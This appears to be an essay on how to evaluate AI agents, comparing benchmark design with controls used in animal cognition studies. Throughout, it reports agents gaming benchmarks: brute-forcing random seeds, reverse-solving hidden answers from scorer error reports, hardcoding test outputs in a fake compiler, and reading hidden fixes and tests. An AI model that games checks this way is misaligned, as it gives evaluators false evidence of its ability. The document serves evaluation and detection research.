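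This is good evidence that crows depend on feedback when they pull strings, but it does not show that they cannot plan, although the title of the Royal Society's article suggests this. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave the same species problems in which the birds could not see one stage from another. According to *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird intelligence, these crows took a tool to the right apparatus, used it to get a second tool, and used the second tool to get food. They could plan up to three steps ahead. A subject may have an ability but not use it on a task where watching the result usually works well enough.

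### How far luck can go

An agent that guesses blindly will succeed eventually if it may guess often enough. If each try has the same chance *p* of success, and no try affects the next, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all of them fail. An agent with a 2% chance per try will succeed at least once in 50 tries about 64% of the time. Testers call this quantity pass@k, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. A report that gives 64% for one agent at pass@50 and 64% for another at pass@1 is describing agents of very different reliability.

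A high pass@k can still be useful. If a programmer can reliably check a fix, one success in fifty inexpensive attempts may be enough. But in a test, the scorer often identifies the one success among the 49 failures by using answers that nobody would have in practice. The single-attempt rate is then a better guide to what a user would get.

The formula can also help to separate learning from luck. Testers can measure the success rate of fresh attempts, calculate what *k* of them would achieve, and compare that with an agent that keeps its notes and results between attempts. They have to do this for each task separately. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance per try on one task and no chance on another. After 50 tries at each, it will have solved about 43% of such tasks on average. Putting the average rate of 2% into the formula gives 64%, so testers who did this would expect too much from luck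 and could overlook some real learning.

*EdgeBench* includes a direct comparison of this kind. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, with only the best one counted. The unbroken run scored 43.0 out of 100 and the best of six attempts scored 36.1, so luck and fresh starts do not explain the long run's whole score. But the 6.9-point difference does not measure learning alone, because even an agent with nothing left to learn cannot finish a five-hour piece of work in two-hour attempts, however many it makes.

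Luck matters most when a test counts only the best of many results. *EdgeBench* does this, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). While building a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, its developers saw an agent exploit the rule. The agent's program had used a fixed seed, the starting number that determines all of a program's random choices. The agent removed the seed after recognising that more variable results would improve its chance of a very high score. Across 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The average better describes how well the program plays.

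In another task, teaching a simulated robot to walk, the scorer used the same random seed every time. One agent's program scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. The developers then changed the scorer to use several hidden seeds.

Testers can avoid such problems by counting only the first attempt, but that leaves out the ability to improve on it, which people want from agents. On 18 *EdgeBench* tasks, selected because models did about equally well on their first submission, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. First-attempt scores would have shown almost no progress between the two models.

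Scores per action are a compromise that lets an agent learn as it goes but gives it less credit the more it has to try. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. Such a measure still needs to be paired with a score for the result. In *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of submissions that improved on its previous best, but after 12 hours it was 12 points behind Opus 4.8. The two measures can differ in this way because the share counts small improvements as much as large ones.

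All these measures depend on what counts as an attempt. An agent that submits once may have run its program two hundred times beforehand. Shao and colleagues describe an extreme case from a test they had built to probe for hidden shortcuts. The task was a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between several options and has to learn by trial which one gives the highest reward in the current circumstances. The test harness produced these circumstances with a random number generator that always gives the same sequence for the same seed. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds on its own copy of the generator until one reproduced the first round to within 10⁻¹². It could then predict the later rounds, and it chose the best option in each of them.

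A match that close is practically never a coincidence. Even if the first round had consisted of a single number between 0 and 1, the chance that any of 200,000 wrong seeds would match it would be less than one in a million. Judged by its moves in the game, this agent would look exceptionally able, since it never chose a poor option. The harness did not count the 200,000 wrong seeds it had tried. The code read no private files and might have looked like ordinary preparation to anyone who did not know how the harness produced its numbers. Changing the seed would not have stopped the agent, but using a generator that it could not copy would have.

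### What the scorer gives away

The scorer's feedback can help an agent more than extra attempts. In one task that *EdgeBench* later revised or dropped, the agent had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder. After each submission, the scorer returned the size of the error for every test case. The agent treated these errors as equations and solved them for the hidden answers.

Suppose an agent has to find a single number. It submits 0 and learns that it is off by 5, so the answer must be 5 or −5. It then submits 5, and the next reply settles which. In the real task, the agent made more than 400 submissions, then handed in a table of the answers and got a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used a physical model of the flow scored 0.165. Shao and colleagues take the difference, 0.835, as the score gap. This gap is rough because the lower score is the best honest result the developers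 had seen, and this agent might have scored differently without the replies. The case also involves only one agent on one unfinished task, so it shows what detailed replies can give away but not how often agents use them.

Less detailed replies leak less information, and the maximum can be calculated. A reply of "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit. Specifying a number to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits, so 400 pass/fail replies could reveal at most about 40 such numbers. An error reported to six digits can carry almost 20 bits. *EdgeBench* made replies less detailed where they could reveal the answers, limited the number of submissions and imposed waiting times between them. These measures also hinder an honest agent, which may need to know which case went wrong in order to understand why.

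Another option is to give the agent unlimited feedback from one set of tests and score it on another. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each visible test checks one feature, such as sorting or grouping the records in a database. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features the way a real user would. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the result the reward hacking gap.

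One blatant exploit came from an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table.

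Such exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written working features that did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping records could not find the columns that its code for joining tables had produced. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate, so the name of their measure is too strong. A test that combines three features is also harder than a test of one, so an imperfect program will do worse on it even if the agent did not cheat. The real compiler had a gap of 10 points without any cheating. A gap of 10 or 20 points may therefore only show that the held-out tests were harder, but a gap of 97 needs another explanation. Small gaps would be easier to interpret if the held-out tests matched the visible ones in kind and difficulty.

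Longer searches did not reliably close the gaps, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. The gap for the compiler rose by 25 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to conflicting requirements that the larger set of tests placed on closely connected code.

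### When iteration is a shortcut

Good programmers run a program, read the error message and try again, so an agent that does the same is not cheating. Copying out the hidden answers from 400 error reports is a shortcut. Both are trial and error, so testers need another way to tell them apart. Shao and colleagues ask whether the test's designers meant the feedback to stand in for the target ability, but designers often haven't considered this. It is more practical to ask whether someone doing the job for real would get the same feedback.

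Error messages pass this test, and so do the results of tests that the agent has written itself and the score in NetHack, which players normally see. But an engineer who wants to predict the flow behind a cylinder can't be told how far off each guess is, because if someone already knew the answer, the prediction wouldn't be needed.

The amount of feedback matters as well as the kind. In *EdgeBench*'s office tasks, agents receive several rounds of criticism meant to resemble a client's comments on a draft. A real client would stop commenting long before the 400th draft. Testers could limit submissions to the number of rounds the job would normally allow.

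The answer can also depend on what the testers say they are measuring. In one *EdgeBench* task, an agent driven by GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected, using the original data. It made 224 submissions, and the scorer returned how closely each part of its result matched. Only 27 submissions noticeably improved the best score. At one stage the agent kept adjusting its estimate of the masses involved until the score for that part rose from 64 to 89. *EdgeBench* presents the run as a good example of learning from feedback. That is right if the test measures skill at reproducing a known analysis, and the run is fair evidence of that skill, since the published result is there to compare with. The run is much weaker evidence that the agent could analyse a new signal, because no such scores would exist and tuning the masses to raise a score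 is uncomfortably close to what the agent did with the fluid.

The criterion does not catch every shortcut. The agent that wrote the false compiler had only feedback that it would also get in practice, since developers do give agents visible tests. Held-out tests revealed the shortcut. Testers therefore have to check both where the feedback comes from and whether the result works on cases that the feedback never covered.

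To find out how much an agent's score depends on the scorer's replies, testers could withhold them and leave the agent everything else, including its tools, its own tests and the full working time. This is gentler than allowing a single attempt without feedback of any kind, which would handicap a good programmer about as much as the plywood may have handicapped the crows. The *EdgeBench* harness already has most of what this test requires, because it scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result. If the score holds up without the replies, the agent did not need them. Some of any drop may have a cause other than shortcuts, such as vague instructions that the replies had clarified.

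Testers could separate these possibilities with something like Thorndike's box Z, keeping the task and the scorer but replacing the hidden answers with arbitrary numbers that knowledge of the subject could not help an agent predict. An agent whose score still rose well above that of a blind guess would have to be getting the numbers from the scorer's replies or from a leak elsewhere. Testers would learn less from an agent whose score stayed low, since it might have been able to work out the numbers from the replies but not tried.

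## Changing the surface and keeping the structure

An agent that remembers the answer from its training needs only one attempt, no feedback and no network, so restricting these will not reveal the memorisation. The trace may show no sign of it either. Shao and colleagues sorted 53 Frontier Science runs by hand and classed three as memorised answers that the agent gave without using any tool. Their automatic detector, which looks for signs that an agent used something the test had exposed, flagged none of the three.

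The main control against recall is a transfer test, a new task that keeps the structure of the old one and changes its surface, or the reverse. For the Django bug, testers could put the same faulty dollar sign into an invented program that checks product codes, with different file names and a newly worded bug report. An agent that understands the fault can still repair it, but one that remembers only which line of Django changed has nothing to copy. For the reverse test, they could keep Django's file and most of the original report but change the request, for instance by asking the program to accept a name ending in a line break and remove the break. The remembered fix would fail because it rejects the name.

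### Tubes and tables with traps

Animal researchers use transfer tests to find out what a subject has learned from a task it can already do. In the trap-tube, food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in its floor, and an animal that moves the food over the hole loses it. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, reports that three of six New Caledonian crows learned to avoid the hole. They might have learned something trivial, such as pulling away from the hole's blue rim, so the researchers removed the rim and other irrelevant features. The three crows still succeeded. They then solved the trap-table, where a bird chooses between two pieces of food on a flat surface, one of them behind a hole. The table looks nothing like the tube, but food moved over the hole is still lost.

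To check whether the first three crows solved the table only because crows dislike holes, the researchers gave it to eight crows with no experience of the tube. None did better than chance. Their failure also makes it unlikely that the first three were clever birds that would have solved the table without that experience. If half of all crows could do that, the chance that all eight would fail is 1 in 256.

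The three crows failed a further test, in which the tube had two holes but only one had a base and so worked as a trap. Taylor concludes that they knew food must not cross a hole but had not worked out why, because a bird that understood falling would have paid attention to the base. When the researchers turned the original tube upside down, which made the trap harmless, the crows stopped avoiding it. This is less impressive than it looks, because adult humans have gone on avoiding the harmless trap, so a failure there would have meant little.

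Rooks did worse. In *Non-tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, Tebbich, Seed and colleagues adapted the tube for birds that do not use tools. Three of seven rooks solved it, but none of the three passed either of two transfer tasks. In another experiment, with a two-trap tube, seven of eight rooks solved the first task, and all seven still solved it when its appearance changed. Six of the seven then failed two tasks that had no visual feature in common. If the researchers had stopped after the change in appearance, they would have credited all seven with a general solution that only one may have had.

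### Stones in a water tube

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises to its beak. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) turned this into six tasks for crows in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*. The crows had first learned to drop stones down a dry tube to release food. In the tests, meat floated out of reach on a cork, and each bird had 20 trials in which to choose between two tubes or two kinds of object. All six tasks relied on water displacement, but a different physical property mattered in each.

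| Better option | Worse option | Crows | Choices of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube of water | Tube of sand | 6 | 76% |
| Sinking object | Floating object | 6 | 88% |
| Solid object | Hollow object | 5 | 89% |
| Narrow tube | Wide tube | 5 | 56% of first choices |
| Wide tube, high water | Narrow tube, water too low | 4 | 87% |
| Tube with a hidden link to the food | Tube without the link | 4 | 49% |

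The crows passed four tasks but did no better than chance on the narrow tube and the hidden link. Some of their success came from learning during the test. In the task with different water levels, every bird dropped at least three objects into the useless tube on the first trial, and the birds began to prefer the other tube between the sixth and eleventh trials.

The hidden-link task, called the U-tube, is a reverse transfer test. One of two wide tubes was connected under the table to a third tube that held the food, so dropping stones into the connected wide tube raised the water in the third. The right action still brought the food closer, but the crows could not see why. A bird that only repeated whatever brought the food closer should have passed. All four crows failed, which Jelbert and colleagues take as a sign that the birds had relied on visible causes in the tasks they passed.

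Other experiments removed the causal link. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, found that crows quickly learned to choose useful objects in the water task, but did not learn to choose between the same kinds of object when the connection with food was arbitrary. Jelbert and colleagues describe similar results with Eurasian jays, which never learned to prefer the rewarded tube when one held red woodchips and the other blue. If the birds had learned the water tasks from reward alone, they should have learned these as well.

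Two later studies weaken the case. Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, suspected that crows drop heavy, solid objects because they resemble the stones used in training. Before the water tasks, they trained five crows to prefer floating or hollow objects. The crows then dropped these useless objects on their first trials and did worse than crows in earlier studies, though they eventually learned. Children given the same training did not do worse than children in earlier studies.

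Miller and colleagues next let four crows use floating objects in a tube that the experimenter secretly filled, and sinking objects in a tube that leaked. When the crows then had both kinds of object and an ordinary tube, they mostly chose the floating ones. This suggests that they chose the objects that had brought a reward rather than using the physics of displacement. But they had just seen the water rise with floating objects and not with sinking ones, so even a bird with some grasp of displacement might have trusted what it saw.

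Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) re-examined the two failures in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*. In the original comparison of narrow and wide tubes, the crows had twelve objects and could get the meat from either tube if they persisted, so they had little reason to choose carefully. When crows had only four objects, enough for the narrow tube but not the wide one, they discriminated between the tubes. Logan and colleagues also moved the two halves of the U-tube apart and gave each wide tube its own narrow one. The task then proved solvable, although they found no sign that crows inferred the hidden link. The earlier failures had therefore depended partly on the apparatus, and the U-tube result is weak evidence that crows need a visible cause.

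### More pairs than a pigeon can memorise

A subject that has seen only a few examples can memorise them all, as Farrer's chimpanzees did with their 17 rules. *Position* also describes a study in which pigeons had to pick the picture that matched a sample. With 24 pictures they memorised associations, but as the set grew towards 768 they switched to a general rule, though nothing else about the task changed.

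Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, explain how to test for such a switch. Their animals had to indicate whether two pictures were the same. A set of *n* pictures gives *n*² ordered pairs, so 8 pictures give 64 pairs and 256 give 65,536. Memorising the pairs quickly gets harder as the set grows, but the rule stays equally simple. At intervals, the researchers tested the animals with pictures they had never seen, using each one only once. Monkeys did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones once the set had reached 128, and pigeons did so at 256. Pigeons trained for equally long on the original 8 pictures showed no transfer to new ones, so practice alone does not explain the change.

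Katz and colleagues insist that an animal should perform as well on new items as on old ones. Suppose that an animal is right 90% of the time with familiar pictures and 70% with new ones, where guessing gives 50%. It could score 70% by using the rule on half of the new trials and guessing on the rest, or by responding to a resemblance between new and old pictures without having any rule.

A small set does not always lead to memorising. In an experiment with only three cartoons, some pigeons had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing. They learned to match, and transferred this to new cartoons. Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all memorised whole displays, and failed even when familiar cartoons appeared in new arrangements.

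Changing the stimuli can also introduce a new shortcut, which is partly why Brannon and Terrace needed seven sets of images for their macaques. When they kept the total dark area constant, images with more dots had smaller dots, and the monkeys could have judged by dot size instead of number. So the researchers had to vary dot size almost at random in another set.

### A list in causal order

Testers of agents can produce far more than 768 stimuli, because a program can generate new tasks on demand. But the tasks may still share a regularity that the testers overlooked. Shao and colleagues built such a case to test their detector. The agent had to write a program for causal discovery, which uses measurements of several variables to work out which ones influence which. The hard part is finding the direction of influence. Rain and umbrella sales rise and fall together, but that pattern alone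 does not reveal which causes the other.

The generator listed its variables in causal order, with every cause ahead of its effects. Each variable therefore had the form

*x*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(some of *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) + noise

and the agent's program considered only earlier variables as possible causes. This settled every direction in advance and left the much easier job of finding which variables were connected. The score jumped from 0.018 to 0.639.

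The remedy is to shuffle the variables, which changes only their positions in the list. A method that infers direction from the measurements should do as well as before. In a random order, each true link is equally likely to run forwards or backwards, so on average the agent's program could get at most half of the directions right. Nobody would spot the problem by reading the code, because researchers often have good reason to assume an order, for example when some measurements come earlier in time. Shao and colleagues constructed this case, so it doesn't show how often agents rely on the order. This agent also did badly without the order, at 0.018, and a good method that doesn't rely on it might narrow the gap.

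A transfer test catches a shortcut only if the change stops the shortcut from working. A new seed would not have stopped the agent that searched through 200,000 seeds in the bandit task, but it would have stopped another agent that wrote the seed 42 into its program. Another test measured a program's speed but used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measured run. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds during the measured run. New inputs for the measured run would have forced the program to do the computation.

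### Remembered bugs

Measuring how much of a test models have memorized is a useful step before altering it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received only the ID of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few pieces of the bug report, without access to the project. Human experts judged the replies and decided whether to reveal more or ask for details. Every model showed signs of leaked knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks. Each could also produce parts of the actual fix or details of the tests on more than 18% of the tasks, which is at least 90 of the 500.

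The 65% probably overestimates the share of memorised tasks. It includes cases in which a model named the right file or the logic of the repair, which a programmer who knows Django well might do from a hint about usernames and line breaks. Exact details of the tests are harder to infer from such a hint. But a model that remembers a fix may also have been able to work it out, just as Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes that it could find without help.

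Researchers can also look for memory in what agents write. The agents in *E2E-SWE* (2026) build whole programs from a specification, and each task is based on a public project. To measure copying, the researchers cut the code into all its overlapping runs of 12 tokens (the words and symbols of the code) and calculated

*C* = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

where *G* is the collection of runs in the agent's code and *R* the collection in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had an overlap above 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and above 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. Standard phrases that every programmer uses can't explain this, because the other models would have used them too. The measure misses an agent that remembers how a program works and writes it in different words.

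*DDBench* (2026), which tests agents on real bugs in distributed systems (programs that run across several computers), is more reassuring. Of 204 successful repairs by agents, 44 shared no line with the published fix. Another 53 closely resembled it, and the researchers read the traces of all 53. They also checked whether agents did better on older bugs or in more popular projects, as agents relying on memory should. They found no strong evidence of memorisation, but they acknowledge that comparing repairs cannot rule it out. Short fixes are also hard to judge, because programmers working independently may well write the same line.

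Companies have begun to adjust their published scores for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline results. Excluding these problems does not show how well the model would have done on them without memorisation.

### Rewritten and newer tasks

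That requires running altered tasks. *Reveree* (2026) did this with reverse engineering, in which an agent works out what a program does without its source code and finds a hidden string, called the flag. The researchers took the puzzles each model had solved, renamed them and reworded their descriptions by hand, and ran the models again with everything else unchanged. On picoCTF, a collection of puzzles for beginners, no model's solve rate changed by more than 5 points. Solve rates dropped on the NYU-CTF collection, but the models still solved most of the altered puzzles in both collections.

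Memory may still have mattered on picoCTF, despite the small change there. The same study found that models could recall picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone, but found little recall on NYU-CTF. The models may have recognised the reworded puzzles, or they may have been able to solve these easy puzzles without relying on memory. Putting a new flag into each program would distinguish these explanations, because a remembered flag would then be wrong.

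Part of each drop may also be due to chance. Because the researchers retested only puzzles that a model had solved, its results could not improve, and any puzzle it failed by chance the second time counted as an effect of the rewording. Rerunning the original puzzles would show how often this happens. If a model failed 6 in 100 of the original puzzles on the second run and 10 in 100 of the reworded ones, only about 4 percentage points of the drop would be due to the rewording.

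The problem statements in *SWE Atlas* change more, because experts rewrote them to describe a goal and leave out many of the details in the original reports. But the code that solves each task is still public, so an agent that works out which project change the task comes from could reproduce that code. *SWE Atlas* reports much less overlap between the agents' solutions and the public code than verbatim recall would produce.

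*TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), in which agents turn clinical rules into working code, includes a reverse test. It keeps the name of a well-known medical instrument, such as a scoring system or questionnaire, but changes its rules. If the usual threshold for treatment is a score of 10 and the altered specification sets it at 12, an agent that reads the specification will write 12, and one that relies on memory will write 10. The wrong answer is unusually informative, like Hans's 14 taps for 3 plus 4, because it matches what the agent would remember. *TEA-Bench-BR* compares its approach with GSM-Symbolic, an earlier study in which models became less accurate at school mathematics problems when only the numbers changed.

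Testers can also avoid old tasks entirely. LiveCodeBench collects programming puzzles published after a model's training data ends, and *TensorBench* (2026) mentions private task sets as another option. Even then, a model may have memorized a similar task.

### When the change makes the task harder

A model may score lower on a new task because the task is harder, and this can be difficult to sort out. *Position* reports GPT-4o's results on transitive inference, which means working out a third comparison from two others. The model scored 97% with animals in order of size and still scored 92% when random strings of letters replaced the names, so it evidently did not need to know anything about animals. Its score fell further when the list contradicted the animals' real sizes, which suggests that such knowledge sometimes got in the way. The three versions differ in little except the names,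 so the comparison is fairly clean.

GPT-4o's chance-level result came from the version in which it learned an order of seven neutral words from feedback. It saw each neighbouring pair ten times and mastered the pairs within three to five trials. The test then used new pairs, such as the second and sixth words. It left out the first word, which had always been right, and the last, which had always been wrong, because a model could have answered pairs containing them from that feedback alone, without learning the order.

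*Position* concludes that the model had no general ability to make transitive inferences. But this version changed three things at once. It removed the word for the relation, spread the information over 60 trials and replaced statements with feedback. The model may never have detected that the words formed an order. Testers could run the same 60 trials and then tell the model that the words are ranked. If its accuracy recovered, the model was able to make the inference but had not detected that the task required it.

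Pigeons have a similar problem with unfamiliar pictures. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that they tend to be wary of anything new, which can make them less accurate even if they know the rule. Success with new stimuli can also be misleading. In one experiment, pigeons trained with red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* explains that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the new colours were hardly new to them and the result was weak evidence of a matching rule.

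Replacing every name in a program with a meaningless code can make an agent's task harder, because it removes information that an honest programmer would use. If testers swap only a few words, though, the model may still recognise the task. To check whether renaming changed the difficulty, testers can randomly assign either the original or the renamed version to programmers who have seen neither. If both groups do equally well, a drop in the model's score on the renamed version is unlikely to come from difficulty alone.

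When the tasks are new, testers can check whether they are harder than the old ones by running an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. Suppose a current model scores 80% on old public tasks and 60% on new ones, while the older model, which can have memorised neither, scores 45% and 40%. The new tasks then seem somewhat harder, and difficulty might explain about 5 of the current model's 20 lost points. This estimate is rough, because the added difficulty may not lower both models' scores by the same amount, but it is better than attributing all 20 points to memorisation.

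The protection weakens once people publish the new tasks. *TensorBench* warns that task descriptions, tests, successful repairs and records of agents at work can all end up in later training data. A private set stays useful longer, but testers who run it on a company's servers also send the company the tasks. Testers can use a generator to make a fresh set for every model. They would still have to check for regularities like the causal order, which a model could learn from earlier sets without remembering any of the tasks.

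## Reading errors and traces

Two agents can get the same score in every condition of an experiment and still work in different ways. The controls described so far compare scores, so they would not reveal this difference, but a subject's mistakes may. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend signature testing, which means looking for the errors, biases and other patterns that a particular process leaves behind, because many processes can produce the same success. Taylor (2015) had already complained, in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, that a century of asking only whether animals can solve problems had led to many arguments and little progress.

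Clever Hans tapped 14 times for 3 plus 4, an error characteristic of his cue-reading. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* describes an experiment that used great apes' errors to look for a learned habit. In the game, an ape makes two choices among two pairs of cups, with one reward in each pair. If the first cup is empty, the reward must be in the cup beside it, so an ape that reasons by elimination stays with that pair. If the first cup holds a reward, the ape should move to the other pair. But an ape could do equally well by habit, switching pairs after a win and staying after a loss, without working out where the rewards are.

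In the control trials, an ape with that habit might choose correctly, then switch to the other pair and find nothing. The Twycross apes had already done an experiment whose rewards could have taught them the habit. If they had learned it, they should have made this error more often than the Edinburgh apes. They made it less often (37.0% against 54.2%), and the overall pattern of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The Twycross apes had therefore probably not learned the habit from their rewards. They still made surprisingly many mistakes, so this does not prove that they reasoned by elimination.

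Agents' errors can be just as informative. In one *OWE-Bench* task, the agent writes a program that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional models. The best program by Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 (out of 1) on two hidden parts of the same kinds. It gave one, a flange, an oversized outline and a cut-back top edge. In the other, a bracket, it put a short, straight block in place of a leaning upright. A program that was generally poor at reading drawings should have made mistakes on the examples too. The mistakes on the hidden parts were in details that the examples did not cover, which suggests that Argon had fitted its program to the examples.

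In a related task, some agents' programs looked up the name of the part's family and returned a stored example, without reading the drawings. Such a program also scores close to zero on a new part, but its wrong answer is a well-formed copy of an old part.

Successes can also form a suspicious pattern. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends looking closely at runs that succeed in very few steps and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. When an agent passes nearly everything, there are few errors to study, so testers have to look at how it passed.

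### From exposure to credit

Animal researchers seldom have a full record of what their subject saw. Bastos and Taylor (2020) realised after their study of kea, a New Zealand parrot, that the birds might have glimpsed coloured tokens between the experimenter's fingers. For *Addendum*, their correction to the study, three independent coders reviewed the video of all 720 trials. Both of the experimenter's hands were visible in only 432, and in 10 of those the bird might have seen a token. The coders could not tell from the video whether the bird might have seen one in the other 288.

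Testers can often find out exactly what an agent saw by reading its trace. But a single run can involve hundreds of millions of tokens, so most auditors have AI models read the traces.

HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues published in July 2026, is a procedure for auditing traces from any agentic evaluation. It checks whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. All three were true of a SWE-bench Pro task about Ansible, a program for managing computers. The agent could read the repaired code and the hidden tests in its environment. It ran the hidden tests, then confirmed that the files it had changed were identical to the repaired versions, and its submission passed.

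If the agent had read the repaired code but nothing from it had reached the submission, HackDetect would not have recorded a misleading score. It also would not record one for an agent that copied hidden answers but got no credit for them. But it does record one for the empty WildClawBench submission that got full marks, because that score is misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

The audit begins with software that flags suspicious events in the trace, deliberately including too many. An AI judge, normally OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then examines one event at a time. It gets the task's rules and the score, and it can open the saved files but cannot run anything. The judge must cite the lines that support its verdict, and the software rejects citations to lines that do not exist. In the Ansible run, the software also flagged the agent for reading a system setting, which the judge found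 to be a harmless part of the agent's own checking script.

HackDetect sorts exposures by where they enter the test.

| Source of exposure | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public or famous solution | A SWE-bench Pro task whose name contains the identifier of the published fix |
| Hidden state | Files or settings meant to stay hidden | The repaired Ansible code |
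| Generation mechanism | A regularity in how the test makes its tasks | A searchable seed, or variables listed in causal order |
| Interaction feedback | Replies that reveal the answer | Error reports from which an agent can calculate hidden values |
| Evaluation pipeline | A fault in the timing or scoring | Full marks for an empty submission |

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. The share of positives was 67.0% on Frontier Science and 66.7% on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. No other sample exceeded 21.7%, and five had no positives.

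These percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the samples were chosen in different ways. Five samples, including all three from the SWE-bench family, contained only traces that the researchers had already picked out as suspicious. The 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified is therefore a rate among suspicious runs, and the rate among all runs is presumably much lower. The Frontier Science sample contained only successful runs, and its 331 positives are about a third of the 960 runs the agents made on that benchmark. They are also more than three quarters of the positives in the whole audit, so an average over all 15 benchmarks would mostly reflect Frontier Science.

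Four of the five samples without positives came from internal test suites, and several of the researchers work at the Chinese company Tencent. Low rates are plausible for internal suites because private tests have no published solutions to find, but outsiders cannot check these rates.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To find out how far to trust the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with their own on the 53 Frontier Science traces they had sorted by hand.

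| Label given by people | HackDetect positive | HackDetect negative |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out by the agent | 2 | 10 |
| Recalled without using a tool | 0 | 3 |

HackDetect flagged 31 runs, of which 29 were copies, a precision of 0.94. It caught 29 of the 38 copies that people had found, a recall of 0.76. Neither figure includes the three cases of pure memory, which left nothing in the trace for HackDetect to find. Because HackDetect flagged fewer runs than the number of copies people found, the 67% for Frontier Science is probably too low.

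Precision depends on how common copying is, and copies were very common in this sample. If only 50 of 1,000 runs were copies and HackDetect had the same detection and false-alarm rates as here (29 in 38 and 2 in 12), it would catch about 38 copies and wrongly flag about 158 honest runs. Only about one positive in five would be right. The false-alarm rate must be far lower on some tests, because HackDetect flagged none of the 820 traces in the five samples without positives. Twelve honest runs are too few to measure the rate, and testers should check such a detector again on any new test where they want to use it.

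Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They had two AI models look for traces in which the agent could reach the answer, and compared the models' verdicts with people's. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the confirmed cases and wrongly flagged 16% of the other traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. When a flag from either model counted, the two together caught 75% and wrongly flagged 20%.

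One clear shortcut came from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research. The agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot, but it read the labels in the plotting program's code and never ran anything. By contrast, the AI reviewers wrongly flagged almost every trace on CVE-Bench, where looking for information that a website's owner meant to keep secret is part of the task.

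An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was large enough. If a share *p* of runs contain a shortcut and the reviewer catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is

(1 − *sp*)^*n*

provided the runs are independent. To rule out a rate of 5% with reasonable confidence, Mohl and colleagues calculate that testers need about 75 clean traces from a reviewer who catches 80% of cases, or about 120 from one who catches half. In *OWE-Bench*, auditors found no attempt to cheat in 208 runs by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If they would have caught half of any attempts, a true rate of almost 3% is still compatible with that result.

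### What auditors count

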